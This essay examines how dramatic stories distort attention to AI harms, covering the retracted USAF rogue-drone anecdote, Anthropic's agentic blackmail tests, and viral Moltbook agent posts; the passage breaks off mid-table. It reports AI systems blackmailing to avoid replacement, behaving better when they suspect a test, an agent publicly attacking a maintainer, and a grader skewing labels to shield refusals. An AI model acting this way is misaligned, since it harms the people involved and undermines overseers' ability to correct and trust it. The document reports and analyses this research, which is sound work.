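# How dramatic stories shape which AI harms get attention

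## How one story comes to stand for a risk

Most people learn about the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) from accounts of single events, such as a conversation with a chatbot before a death, a driverless car that hits a pedestrian, or a model that misbehaves in a laboratory test. These accounts influence which harms newspapers cover, companies fix and legislators regulate. Some are accurate, others leave out an important condition when retold, and a few describe events that never happened. Since the 1970s, psychologists and legal scholars have studied how vivid cases affect people's judgment of risk, mostly for diseases, accidents, crime and pollution. Much of that work also applies to AI.

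### The drone that "killed its operator"

In May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aerospace, held a two-day conference in London on the future of air and space combat. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, was one of nearly 70 speakers. The Society's write-up, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), covered his talk in a few paragraphs near the end, under a heading about whether Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, was already here.

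Hamilton reportedly described a simulated test in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave or withheld final approval for each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites and lost points when the operator refused a strike, so it killed the operator. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone attacked the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

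Snippets of the write-up soon circulated on Twitter. The programmer Simon Willison posted the key passage on his blog on June 1 and later added a correction (Willison, 2023). News sites also picked up the story. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) examined a tweet that had hundreds of shares. The tweet told the story in five short sentences without using the word "simulation", so readers had to open the attached screenshot to learn that nobody had died.

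Vice quickly corrected *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*, according to the update log at the foot of the article. At 8:37 on the evening of June 1, the editors put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that no actual human had died. Shortly before one in the morning, they added the Air Force's denial that it had run any such simulation. At 7:30 they added a statement from Hamilton, passed on by the Society, that he "misspoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, "nor would we need to" to see that the outcome was plausible. Full Fact could not establish where the thought experiment came from and noted that outsiders cannot check every simulation the Air Force runs, but the only source for the event had withdrawn his account.

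Retellings continued all the same. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, a fact check for PolitiFact, traced an Instagram video, posted on the day of the correction, in which a popular YouTuber told the story as something that had happened in Air Force training. (He may have recorded it before the correction appeared.)

In *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, an article for Vox, the policy writers Kaushik and Korda argued that sensational accounts such as the drone story push lawmakers toward the wrong kind of rule. Vox had itself run the drone story. Their main example is the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are one class of device, used only to destroy or to threaten destruction, and only states control them. AI covers everything from social media algorithms to medical diagnostics, and private citizens use it. A legislator thinking of a killer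 robot may therefore choose controls suited to a bomb and miss more immediate harms. One of the two writers, for example, had got ChatGPT to give instructions for a fertilizer explosive and for adapting it into a radiological weapon.

That example is itself a single striking case, which complicates their complaint, although unlike the drone story, it happened. Their argument about regulation is a forecast, and only the record of particular cases can show whether dramatic stories produce worse rules.

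### Anecdotes, incidents and rates

Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek said that Hamilton's remarks were "meant to be anecdotal", and Defense One used the word in its headline, *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). She seems to have meant "hypothetical". In the sense relevant to risk research, an anecdote is an account of a single event, true or not, that someone offers as evidence about a wider risk. The drone story fit that definition before the correction, and still did afterward for anyone who kept telling it.

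Had the drone simulation taken place, it would have revealed a hazard, a circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly cause harm but has not yet done so. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly caused it, whether this is proven or only alleged. The simulation would not have qualified, because the operator's "death" would have been only an entry in a computer's score. A near miss lies between the two. An example would be a real drone aiming a live missile at its operator before a technician cut the link in time.

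None of these words shows how often a harm occurs. Working that out requires knowing the exposure, which is the amount of opportunity for harm, counted for example in users, conversations or miles driven. The harm rate is the amount of harm divided by the exposure. News stories track neither quantity well, because the number of stories depends on the product of the exposure, the harm rate and the share of harmful cases that reporters hear of and choose to cover.

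Take an imaginary chatbot that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. All the figures are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 10 million | 100 million | 200 million |
| People harmed | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Harm rate per million conversations | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Share of cases that become stories | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |
| Stories | 5 | 40 | 20 |

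Between the first year and the second, the number of stories rises eightfold while the harm rate falls by 60 percent. Stories increase because use grows tenfold and the press, now alert to the subject, covers twice the share of cases. A reader of the news would conclude that the chatbot had become far more dangerous. In the third year, the press turns to other subjects, and the number of stories falls by half while the harm rate rises again.

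The falling rate in year two isn't reassuring either, because three hundred more people were harmed than in the year before, and a health ministry that must treat them cares about the total. The rate is useful for judging whether a conversation with the chatbot has become safer, and the total for judging how much damage the chatbot does. Nobody can work out either figure from a count of stories without also knowing the share of cases that get covered, and real cases drop out of the record at several stages before they reach the news.

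### Why vivid cases spread

People rarely know how often a harm occurs, so they estimate it in other ways. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described how people judge the frequency of a kind of event by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they named the availability heuristic. In one demonstration, they asked people whether a word in English text is more likely to start with K or to have K as its third letter. Words are easier to recall by their first letter, so most people chose the first option, though the second is more common. The shortcut works fairly well most of the time because common things are usually easy to recall. It misleads people when examples are memorable for reasons unrelated to frequency, as with a machine that turns on its master.

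People judging the risks of AI have little to go on besides the stories they remember. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes in its review of earlier studies that news coverage influences opinion about new technologies more when people have little personal experience of them. Many people can compare a story about a chatbot with their own conversations with one, but hardly anyone has personal experience of how a military drone is trained.

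*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how a belief about a risk spreads from individuals to a whole public. The process usually starts with a striking event. People talk about the event, which makes it easier to recall. This makes the danger seem more likely, which leads people to talk about it more. Kuran and Sunstein called this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade and distinguished two motives that drive it.

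One mechanism is informational. A person who knows little about a risk takes other people's apparent belief as evidence. Kuran and Sunstein stress that this isn't irrational, because someone who can't investigate often does well to follow those who seem to know. But the evidence looks stronger than it is. Someone who saw the drone story on June 1 could have found it on Twitter, on a blog and on several news sites, with a colonel's name and rank attached. They might reasonably have counted these as independent reports, although all of them were based on a few paragraphs about one talk.

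The other motive is reputational. Once a belief looks like the norm in some group, people voice it, or keep their doubts to themselves, to win approval or avoid censure. Less dissent then appears in public, so the belief looks better founded to the next person who relies on it. This can happen within a small circle, such as a group of activists, without affecting the wider public. In the drone story, the reputational part is hard to trace, unlike the informational part. According to Full Fact, the BBC reported that a number of defense and AI experts were very skeptical from the start, so expressing doubt cannot have carried much reputational risk, and Hamilton's correction arrived before opinion had time to settle. Kuran and Sunstein allow for such counter-mechanisms, which keep a belief in line with the facts.

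Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people in government, the media, business or campaign groups who understand how cascades work and try to start them by drawing attention to a chosen case and offering an interpretation of it. Their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both. For example, companies that want limits on lawsuits publicize unusually large damages awards, and environmental groups point to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. In the AI debate, a company with a safety product to sell, a researcher who fears catastrophe or a lawyer for a bereaved family could do the same, and any of them may be right about the risk.

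A case spreads further when it involves a specific person. The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to care more about, and do more for, one known individual than a larger number of people presented only as a number. The operator in the drone story had no name or family, so the story depended on its plot to spread. When relatives attribute a death to a chatbot, there is a photograph of the person who died and a mother who can testify before a committee.

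Dramatic stories also influence legislators, who have their own reason to act quickly. A bill may stall for years because no one gains by advancing it. Then a sudden event, which political scientists call a focusing event, brings the problem wide news coverage, and for some weeks politicians find it harder to oppose a law than to vote for one. Kuran and Sunstein's list of possible cascades includes the enforcement of Megan's Law, which is named after a murdered child and informs American communities when a convicted sex offender moves in. Laws passed this quickly tend to fit the case that prompted them, whether or not that case was typical.

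### Deaths in the news and deaths in fact

The gap between how often a harm occurs and how much coverage it gets is easiest to measure where good records exist, as they do for causes of death. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares American deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with the articles that mentioned each cause in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the website of Fox News. These causes accounted for about three-quarters of all deaths in the country that year. Heart disease and cancer made up 56 percent of the deaths from these causes and received 7 percent of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together received more than half of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the United States that year, it was over 18,000 times.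 The three outlets differed little, despite their different politics.

Hannah Ritchie and her co-authors at Our World in Data explain why murders get more news coverage than heart disease. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so the headline would be the same each morning, whereas each murder has its own victim and story, and readers click on it. Ritchie and her co-authors worry that readers take the news for a sample of the world, though they do not want newspapers to match the mortality tables. In 23 of 27 Gallup surveys since 1993, most Americans said that crime had risen since the year before, although it fell a great deal over that period.

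Distorted news does not necessarily distort people's beliefs in the same way. Textbooks have long concluded that it does from a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, who asked Americans to estimate the yearly deaths from 41 causes. They reported that people overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and underestimated quiet ones such as diabetes. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) ran the statistical test that no one had run on those data, and added two later studies that had asked about the same causes in Germany and Switzerland. The media gave too much coverage to dramatic deaths in all three studies, but people's estimates showed the matching error only in the original one. Across the three together, the data were about seven times more likely if people misjudge dramatic and undramatic deaths to the same degree than if they misjudge them differently. The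 number of people in their own circle whom respondents could recall having died of each cause did predict their estimates.

Pachur's samples were small (74, 45 and 85 people), and an analysis of rank order can miss finer errors. Still, the result narrows what one can claim. Pachur leaves standing the evidence that the media affect how concerned people are and what governments put on their agendas; it is the estimate of frequency that did not follow the news. Our World in Data cites a survey that fits this: of the Americans who often get local crime news, 33 percent were extremely concerned that crime would affect them or their family, against 10 percent of those who rarely do. (Worried people may also seek out such news, and some live where there is more crime.)

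The public may judge the risks of AI less well than it judges causes of death. Pachur's respondents could correct the impression newspapers gave by drawing on memory, because everyone knows people who have died. Few people know anyone whom a chatbot or an algorithm has seriously harmed, and those who do may not know that an algorithm was involved.

### What a single case can establish

Anecdotes are still useful because one well-documented event proves that a harm can happen, no matter how often the system is used without incident. If a company maintains that its chatbot cannot give bomb-making instructions, one transcript of it doing so disproves the claim. If the harm is grave enough, that may be all a regulator needs to know. For new or very rare dangers, data on how often they occur comes later, if at all.

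A detailed case can also reveal a mechanism. If statistics show that a system fails more often at night, a step-by-step account of one failure might explain why. The drone story has some merit in this respect, even as fiction, because it illustrates a real difficulty with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its actions. The training favors whatever earns points, including actions the designers never thought to forbid, and penalizing one bad way to earn points may only lead the training to favor another.

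A thought experiment can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not that it operates in practice. A drone in training could learn the strategy Hamilton described only if someone had built a simulation in which a missile could destroy the operator, the drone kept earning points after the operator's death, and it tried attacking the operator often enough to learn from the result. Whether a competent team would build such a simulation is an empirical question, which Hamilton did not address when he said that no one needed to run the experiment.

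Some institutions had the figures and did nothing. Kuran and Sunstein, though concerned about mass scares, write that campaigns built on vivid cases often do good by "overcoming public torpor" and starting debate on problems that have festered for years. To counter the harmful campaigns, they propose insulating civil servants more from sudden public demands and setting up an accessible database of scientific knowledge about risks. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a reply to Sunstein's work on risk, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues object that disputes over risk are also disputes over values, and that expert cost-benefit analysis hides this. The objection applies to the drone story. Someone who heard it and concluded that machines should not make the decision to kill may hold that view however low the failure rate, and a better database would not change it.

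### Four questions

People therefore need to work out what kind of story they have about an AI harm before they can decide how strong it is as evidence, and they can do most of this by asking four questions.

Checking whether a story happened as told requires the earliest available account, because details are lost with each retelling. A story may turn out to be partly accurate, but the drone story did not happen as told.

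The same behavior means something different depending on whether the system acted in ordinary use, in a test whose designers had closed off every other course of action, or with a person prompting it out of view. In the story of Hamilton's drone, the conditions were all invented.

Estimating how common a harm is requires a count of cases and a measure of exposure, and often at least one is missing. In that case, nobody may know how common the harm is, which is different from knowing that it is rare. There is no drone incident to count here, so no rate can be calculated.

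A law that follows a scandal may have been in draft long before it, so the order of events is weak evidence that the story caused the law. Better evidence comes from what legislators and companies did differently and the reasons they gave at the time. The documented changes from the drone story are small: a corrected conference report, three revisions to a Vice headline, some fact checks, and a Vox article about the danger of regulating by anecdote.

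## Claude's blackmail test: an artificial experiment reported as conduct

Colonel Hamilton's rogue drone existed only in a thought experiment. Two years after he described it, a test that researchers actually ran produced a similar story, in which an AI system turns on the person about to stop it. On May 22, 2025, the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with a safety report, or system card, of about 120 pages. Three paragraphs of the report, under the heading "Opportunistic blackmail", led to headlines within a day.

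### What the model faced

The passage describes an evaluation, a test of a model's abilities or conduct. Developers usually run evaluations before release, often in an artificial setting. In this one, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. In the system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation, Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

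Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Claude's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values.

In looser versions of the test, the model strongly favored ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision makers, so the researchers designed a scenario that left it only blackmail or accepting its replacement. The system card reports blackmail in 84 percent of runs of this scenario, which they had built to produce it. It also calls such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", because that description covers the model's behavior across everything the researchers tried.

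### Sixteen models and two kinds of pressure

In June 2025 Anthropic published a fuller study of 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an agent (an AI system that takes actions with software tools over many steps). Alex oversaw the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge, and could send messages without human approval. The model could learn from the inbox that an executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. that day and was having an affair. In the main version, the prompt also gave Alex the goal of serving American interests, while the company was moving toward a more global outlook and had chosen a replacement for Alex that fit this outlook.

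The researchers then removed these pressures to see which mattered. The table gives the share of runs in which selected models resorted to blackmail.

| Model | Replacement threat and conflicting goal | Replacement threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
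| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 0% |

The 96 percent figure, which later accounts repeat most often, comes from the harshest condition. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80 percent to nearly zero without a goal of its own in the prompt. Of the three conditions, the one closest to ordinary office work had neither pressure, and no model blackmailed anyone in it, although the compromising emails were still there to read.

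Anthropic disclosed how it had arranged the rest of the scenario. Emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were temporarily unreachable, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also revised the prompts repeatedly to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. High rates for those two models therefore partly reflect how well the researchers searched for prompts that elicited misbehavior. The rates for other companies' models are more surprising, because nobody had tuned the scenario to them.

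The researchers also acknowledged that their prompts put many important facts close together. This may have created what they call a "Chekhov's gun" effect: a model that has learned from stories may tend to use a detail, such as an affair, because the prompt mentions it. They also wrote that their work "in no way suggested that models have a penchant for blackmailing people spontaneously", and they knew of no such case in real use, with their own models or anyone else's.

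At least one related real event had occurred by the summer of 2026. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a volunteer who maintains a widely used programming library rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him. The paper describes the attack as an attempt to force him to change his mind. The event shows that an agent can put pressure on a named person outside a laboratory, but not how often agents cause such harm. Later counts of scheming in ordinary use don't establish a rate either, because they rely on news reports and users' posts.

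### From the system card to the headline

The system card gave the test's conditions in the same three paragraphs as the result, so reporters could easily find them. Nolan (2025) included nearly all of them in her Fortune article, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*. She explains that the company was fictional, that the testers had prompted the model to think about long-term consequences, and that it had only two real options. She also calls the test "fictional and highly contrived". The headline omits these conditions and gives no sign that the engineer and the affair were invented. The article's first sentence presents blackmail as a habit, saying that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced".

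Other articles changed small details. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) says that the emails were fictional, but also that they were about the model's "creators", which moves the scene from an invented company to Anthropic. Its headline is the most careful of the three because it uses the word "ability". PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put the 84 percent in the headline, as a share of "rollouts". Researchers use that word for a single run of a test, but most people use it for the release of a product, so a reader could easily conclude that Claude blackmails someone in five out of six places where a business installs it. The article opens by denying that the story is clickbait ("Actually, no").

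All three headlines omit that researchers had removed the alternatives the model usually prefers. That fact matters most for judging the result, but it takes a whole sentence to explain. "AI blackmails engineer" is easier to remember and repeat than a statement that the model blackmailed a fictional engineer in most runs of a scenario without those alternatives.

The news coverage also emphasized a different finding than the researchers did. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that many of its most concerning findings involved early versions of Claude Opus 4 obeying harmful instructions, such as readily helping to plan terrorist attacks if the system prompt asked. This happened partly because someone had accidentally left a dataset out of the training. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined an early version and advised against deploying it at all. Nolan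 reported both facts, but well below the blackmail. That order was defensible because Anthropic had largely fixed the obedience problem before release, while the released version still resorted to blackmail in the test. Even so, a model willing to help terrorists because of a missing dataset seems at least as worrying as one that resorts to blackmail in a contrived test, although it makes a much less compelling story.

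Most retellings of an earlier case also make it sound as if the model acted alone. In 2023, OpenAI's system card for its model GPT-4 described how the model had tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model had told the worker that it was a blind person. The New York Times later used the episode in an article on how AI could destroy humanity. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), people who repeat the story rarely mention that a human researcher had suggested TaskRabbit, or that the researcher browsed the web for the model because it could not do so itself. The prompts and the transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the researcher hinted that the model should lie.

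### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield and his co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They use the TaskRabbit story as an example in a broader critique of research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. They cite the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes as a warning of how such research can go wrong.

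That project began with great success. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs of American Sign Language and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers had raised her almost as their own child, and they noted down the most impressive moments without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, was a believer at first and named his own chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. He videotaped every session and counted the signs. The videos showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without knowing it, and that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repeated demand for an orange. Funding for the field dried up after he published.

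Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in studies of scheming. Their first complaint is that these studies rely on anecdotes. Like the water bird, a striking transcript stays in readers' minds after they have forgotten how many runs it took to get. This criticism fits the TaskRabbit episode very well. It fits the June blackmail study less well because the researchers gave rates for every model and published their code, though headlines did treat the study as an anecdote.

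They also object that many studies lack proper controls, while allowing that not every criticism applies to every paper. The June study holds up fairly well here too, because it had a control condition in which the blackmail vanished. That comparison shows that the pressure caused the behavior, but not what a model under pressure does when decent alternatives remain open, which is the situation most real agents would be in. The system card's remark that Claude strongly prefers ethical means bears directly on this question, but the card gives no percentage.

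Summerfield and his colleagues also object to language that assumes a mind, such as the June study's description of models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They compare a model to an accomplished actor who can play a gangster convincingly, which reveals little about what the actor wants or does offstage. They suspect that much of the apparent threat comes from menacing cover stories. If researchers told a model to recommend one dessert and then told it that another was better, it might waver between the two, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down may be doing the same thing.

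The blackmail test shows that a model has the capability to find compromising information, see its use and write the threatening email. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the test reveals relatively little about the model's propensity, or how often it would do this in the world, because the scenario was designed to close off other options and apply strong pressure.

Anthropic would accept most of that. Its researchers describe their work as a search for early warnings, and they conclude that these behaviors "are possibilities". One clear case can show that a behavior is possible, and in 2025 a company about to connect an agent to its executives' email might well have assumed that safety training ruled out blackmail. Summerfield and his colleagues reply that a single case may be a fluke, as when a tennis player wrongly calls a serve out once. That objection is weak here, because Claude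 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs.

Their better reply is that capability without propensity is less dangerous, because people can tell a compliant system what to do. The June study includes a test of this. When the researchers added a direct order not to use anyone's personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 37 percent of runs, down from 96 percent. It also did so in 86 percent of the runs in which nobody had given it a goal, which is evidence against the idea that it was only following instructions. A defender of that idea could answer that the scenario itself works as an instruction, because it so plainly sets up a drama about an AI fighting for survival.

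Even if Claude Opus 4 was playing a part, an agent with a working email account would really send the blackmail message. If a certain kind of inbox can prompt a model to play that part, the owner of such an inbox has a problem, whatever is happening inside the model. The test therefore gave companies good grounds for requiring a person to approve an agent's emails, but no way to estimate how many blackmail attempts to expect.

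### The cause and the new training

Almost a year later, Anthropic published an explanation of the behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) came to favor the view that safety training had left a gap, over the possibilities that training had accidentally rewarded the behavior or that it had spilled over from training in other skills. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all its safety examples were chat conversations, and they did not cover an agent working alone with software tools. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had absorbed in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from an enormous body of text. They think it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. One piece of evidence comes from a related test about sabotaging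 cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) also leaves out part of this explanation. It mentions the science fiction but not the gap in the safety training, which was the part under Anthropic's control. Anthropic was partly responsible for that omission, since the article quotes the company's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The article does warn readers that 96 percent is not a real-world rate.

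Anthropic's researchers first generated thousands of scenarios that resembled the test, kept the responses in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Across three tests of this type, the rate of misbehavior fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When they had the model also reason about its values in the training responses, the rate dropped to about 3 percent.

Next the researchers trained the model on conversations that looked nothing like the test. In these, a human user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants the model to have. The conversations worked as well as the test-like scenarios and required one twenty-eighth as much text. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on invented stories in which AI systems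 behave admirably, and blackmail fell from 65 percent of runs to 19 percent.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for general readers, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation.

### A better model or a better score

Anthropic's own audit found the behavior before any journalist wrote about it, and Kutasov and colleagues say the audit's several findings, including blackmail, had made the need for better safety training clear. They say they concentrated on this test because it differed from the rest of their training material, which made it a good check on whether improvements carried over to new situations. Publicity may have added urgency. Anthropic calls the blackmail example "heavily discussed", but nothing it has published separates the effect of the publicity from that of the finding.

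In the first models with near-perfect scores, Anthropic mostly fixed the blackmail seen in the test, not the broader problem behind it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on scenarios resembling the test, so the run of perfect scores begins with a model that had been trained on similar material. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training lowered the measured rate without reducing misbehavior in a broader automated audit. Most of the problem remained and was harder to detect. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the next model, Claude Opus 4.5.

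From Opus 4.5 onward, Anthropic used the broader methods and left out the test-like scenarios. The scores stayed at zero, and the experimental model trained on ethical advice also did better on an older version of the wider audit. This is reasonable evidence of a real improvement, but it is weakened considerably by the possibility that a model behaves well because it has recognized the test.

In one experiment in the original study, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether the situation was an evaluation or real. It blackmailed in 6.5 percent of the runs where it wrote that it was in an evaluation, and in 55.1 percent of those where it wrote that the situation was real. The researchers warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision, so these figures do not prove that the model held back because it had spotted a test. They do show that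 a low blackmail rate could mean either that a model is unlikely to blackmail or that it recognized the test.

Later models seem to spot tests more readily. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating a model's internal activity into readable text. The researchers applied it to runs of the blackmail test in which Claude had behaved well without writing anything about being tested. The translations still contained lines such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Translations sometimes include invented details, and Anthropic advises reading them for recurring themes, but suspicion of being tested did recur in other tests. In one that gave Claude the chance to delete important files while coding, signs of it appeared in 16 percent of cases, compared with under 1 percent of ordinary conversations. The system card for a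 later model, Claude Mythos 5, also reports significant awareness of testing, which it says the model does not always put into words.

The blackmail study's fame makes this problem worse. Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose pretraining had finished before the study came out, so that their training data could not include the scenario. Newer models may have been trained on dozens of articles about Kyle Johnson's fictional affair, which has been widely covered online since June 2025, and this would make them poor subjects for the test.

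Some evidence suggests that good behavior in the blackmail test was not only a performance for the examiners. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that researchers suppressed the model's internal signals linked to suspicion of a test. The model became more cooperative with people who wanted to misuse it, but its rates of deception and self-preservation changed little, and it still misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without that suppression. If the good behavior had been only a performance, self-preserving behavior should have increased more.

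A score of zero on one test also doesn't rule out failures that nobody has thought to test for. In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for such failures, again in simulations they had steered toward misbehavior. They asked Claude models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as one to help run a surveillance system. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse such orders, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4 percent of the time. When the researchers reversed this consequence in the prompt and changed nothing else, the rate was 3.3 percent.

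Lynch and his co-authors caution that they chose transcripts about matters Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the rate cannot be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary labeling work. Although the finding involves no affair, threat or 5 p.m. deadline, it is arguably more troubling than blackmail, because AI developers increasingly use models to grade other models, and a grader that skews its labels to protect behavior it favors could distort the training of its successors.

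## Moltbook: viral posts by AI agents that people had a hand in

Anthropic published the setup of its blackmail test, so readers could work out how much of the result its researchers had arranged. In January 2026, a bigger story about AI turning against people came from Moltbook, a forum modeled on Reddit where only AI agents were supposed to write while people watched. Outsiders had no similar record of how its posts were produced.

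The forum opened on January 28. Agents mostly reached it through OpenClaw, open-source software that gives a language model a lasting identity and lets it act on its owner's computer. The owner describes the agent's personality, interests and limits in a text file called SOUL.md. A timer called the heartbeat prompts the agent, at intervals of four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to write anything.

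### The posts that spread

Screenshots from Moltbook spread widely on social media within days. Some agents debated whether they were conscious. One announced the Church of Molt, for a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism, and said 63 seats for prophets were still open. Others discussed a language that humans could not follow. Futurism described a post titled "AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", which called people a "plague".

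Elon Musk said Moltbook showed "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI progress is supposed to escape human control. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, called the site "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". Reason (2026) noted that the New York Post told readers that bots were "plotting humanity's downfall".

Jeremy Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) compares this with an older scare. In 2017 researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain over books, hats and balls, and the bots drifted into a shorthand that looked like gibberish. The researchers adjusted the experiment because they wanted bots that could bargain with people, but newspapers reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm. The shorthand helped those bots strike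 deals while they were still in training, whereas the models on Moltbook had finished their training and gained nothing from a secret language. Kahn thinks they asked for one because they had learned from science fiction and Reddit threads that a bot on a forum would. Their training data probably also included coverage of the 2017 scare.

### The first checks

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. 9to5Mac quotes him as saying that two "were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps" and that the third showed "a post that doesn't exist". His employer warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, so he had no obvious motive to play the story down. *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, in The Verge, quotes him as saying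 that scheming by AI "is a real thing that we should care about". Business Today (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review traced the post Karpathy had shared, which called for spaces hidden from humans, to a person posing as a bot.

The cloud security company Wiz found that a key in Moltbook's public code gave access to the entire database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could take over any agent's account or rewrite an existing post, and a person could post as an "agent" with a simple web request. So even a screenshot of a genuine post did not show that an AI had written it. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, an average of about 88 each.

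That ratio shows that the sign-up figure was inflated, since nothing stopped an owner from registering agents in a loop. But it isn't evidence that people wrote the posts, because someone with 88 agents is less likely than someone with one to write each agent's posts by hand.

### Ning Li's timing test

Ning Li, a management researcher at Tsinghua University, made the most ambitious attempt to separate people from agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) reasoned that an agent left to its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner will tell it to post at irregular times. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts, which is their standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) divided by their mean.

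Suppose two agents each post five times, leaving four gaps. The first has gaps of 3, 5, 3 and 5 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 1 hour, so the coefficient of variation is 0.25. The second has gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is about 5.2 hours, so the coefficient is about 1.3. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced, so the first agent would count as autonomous and the second as human-influenced.

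Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts over the first fourteen days. The measure requires at least five posts per account, so Li could classify only 9,838 accounts, about 18 percent of the total. Of these, Li classed 15.3 percent as autonomous and 54.8 percent as human-influenced, and 29.9 percent fell in between.

Li then looked for the first appearance of six viral themes and compared how common each was before the site went offline for repairs and after it returned on February 3.

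| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in prevalence after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably started by a person |
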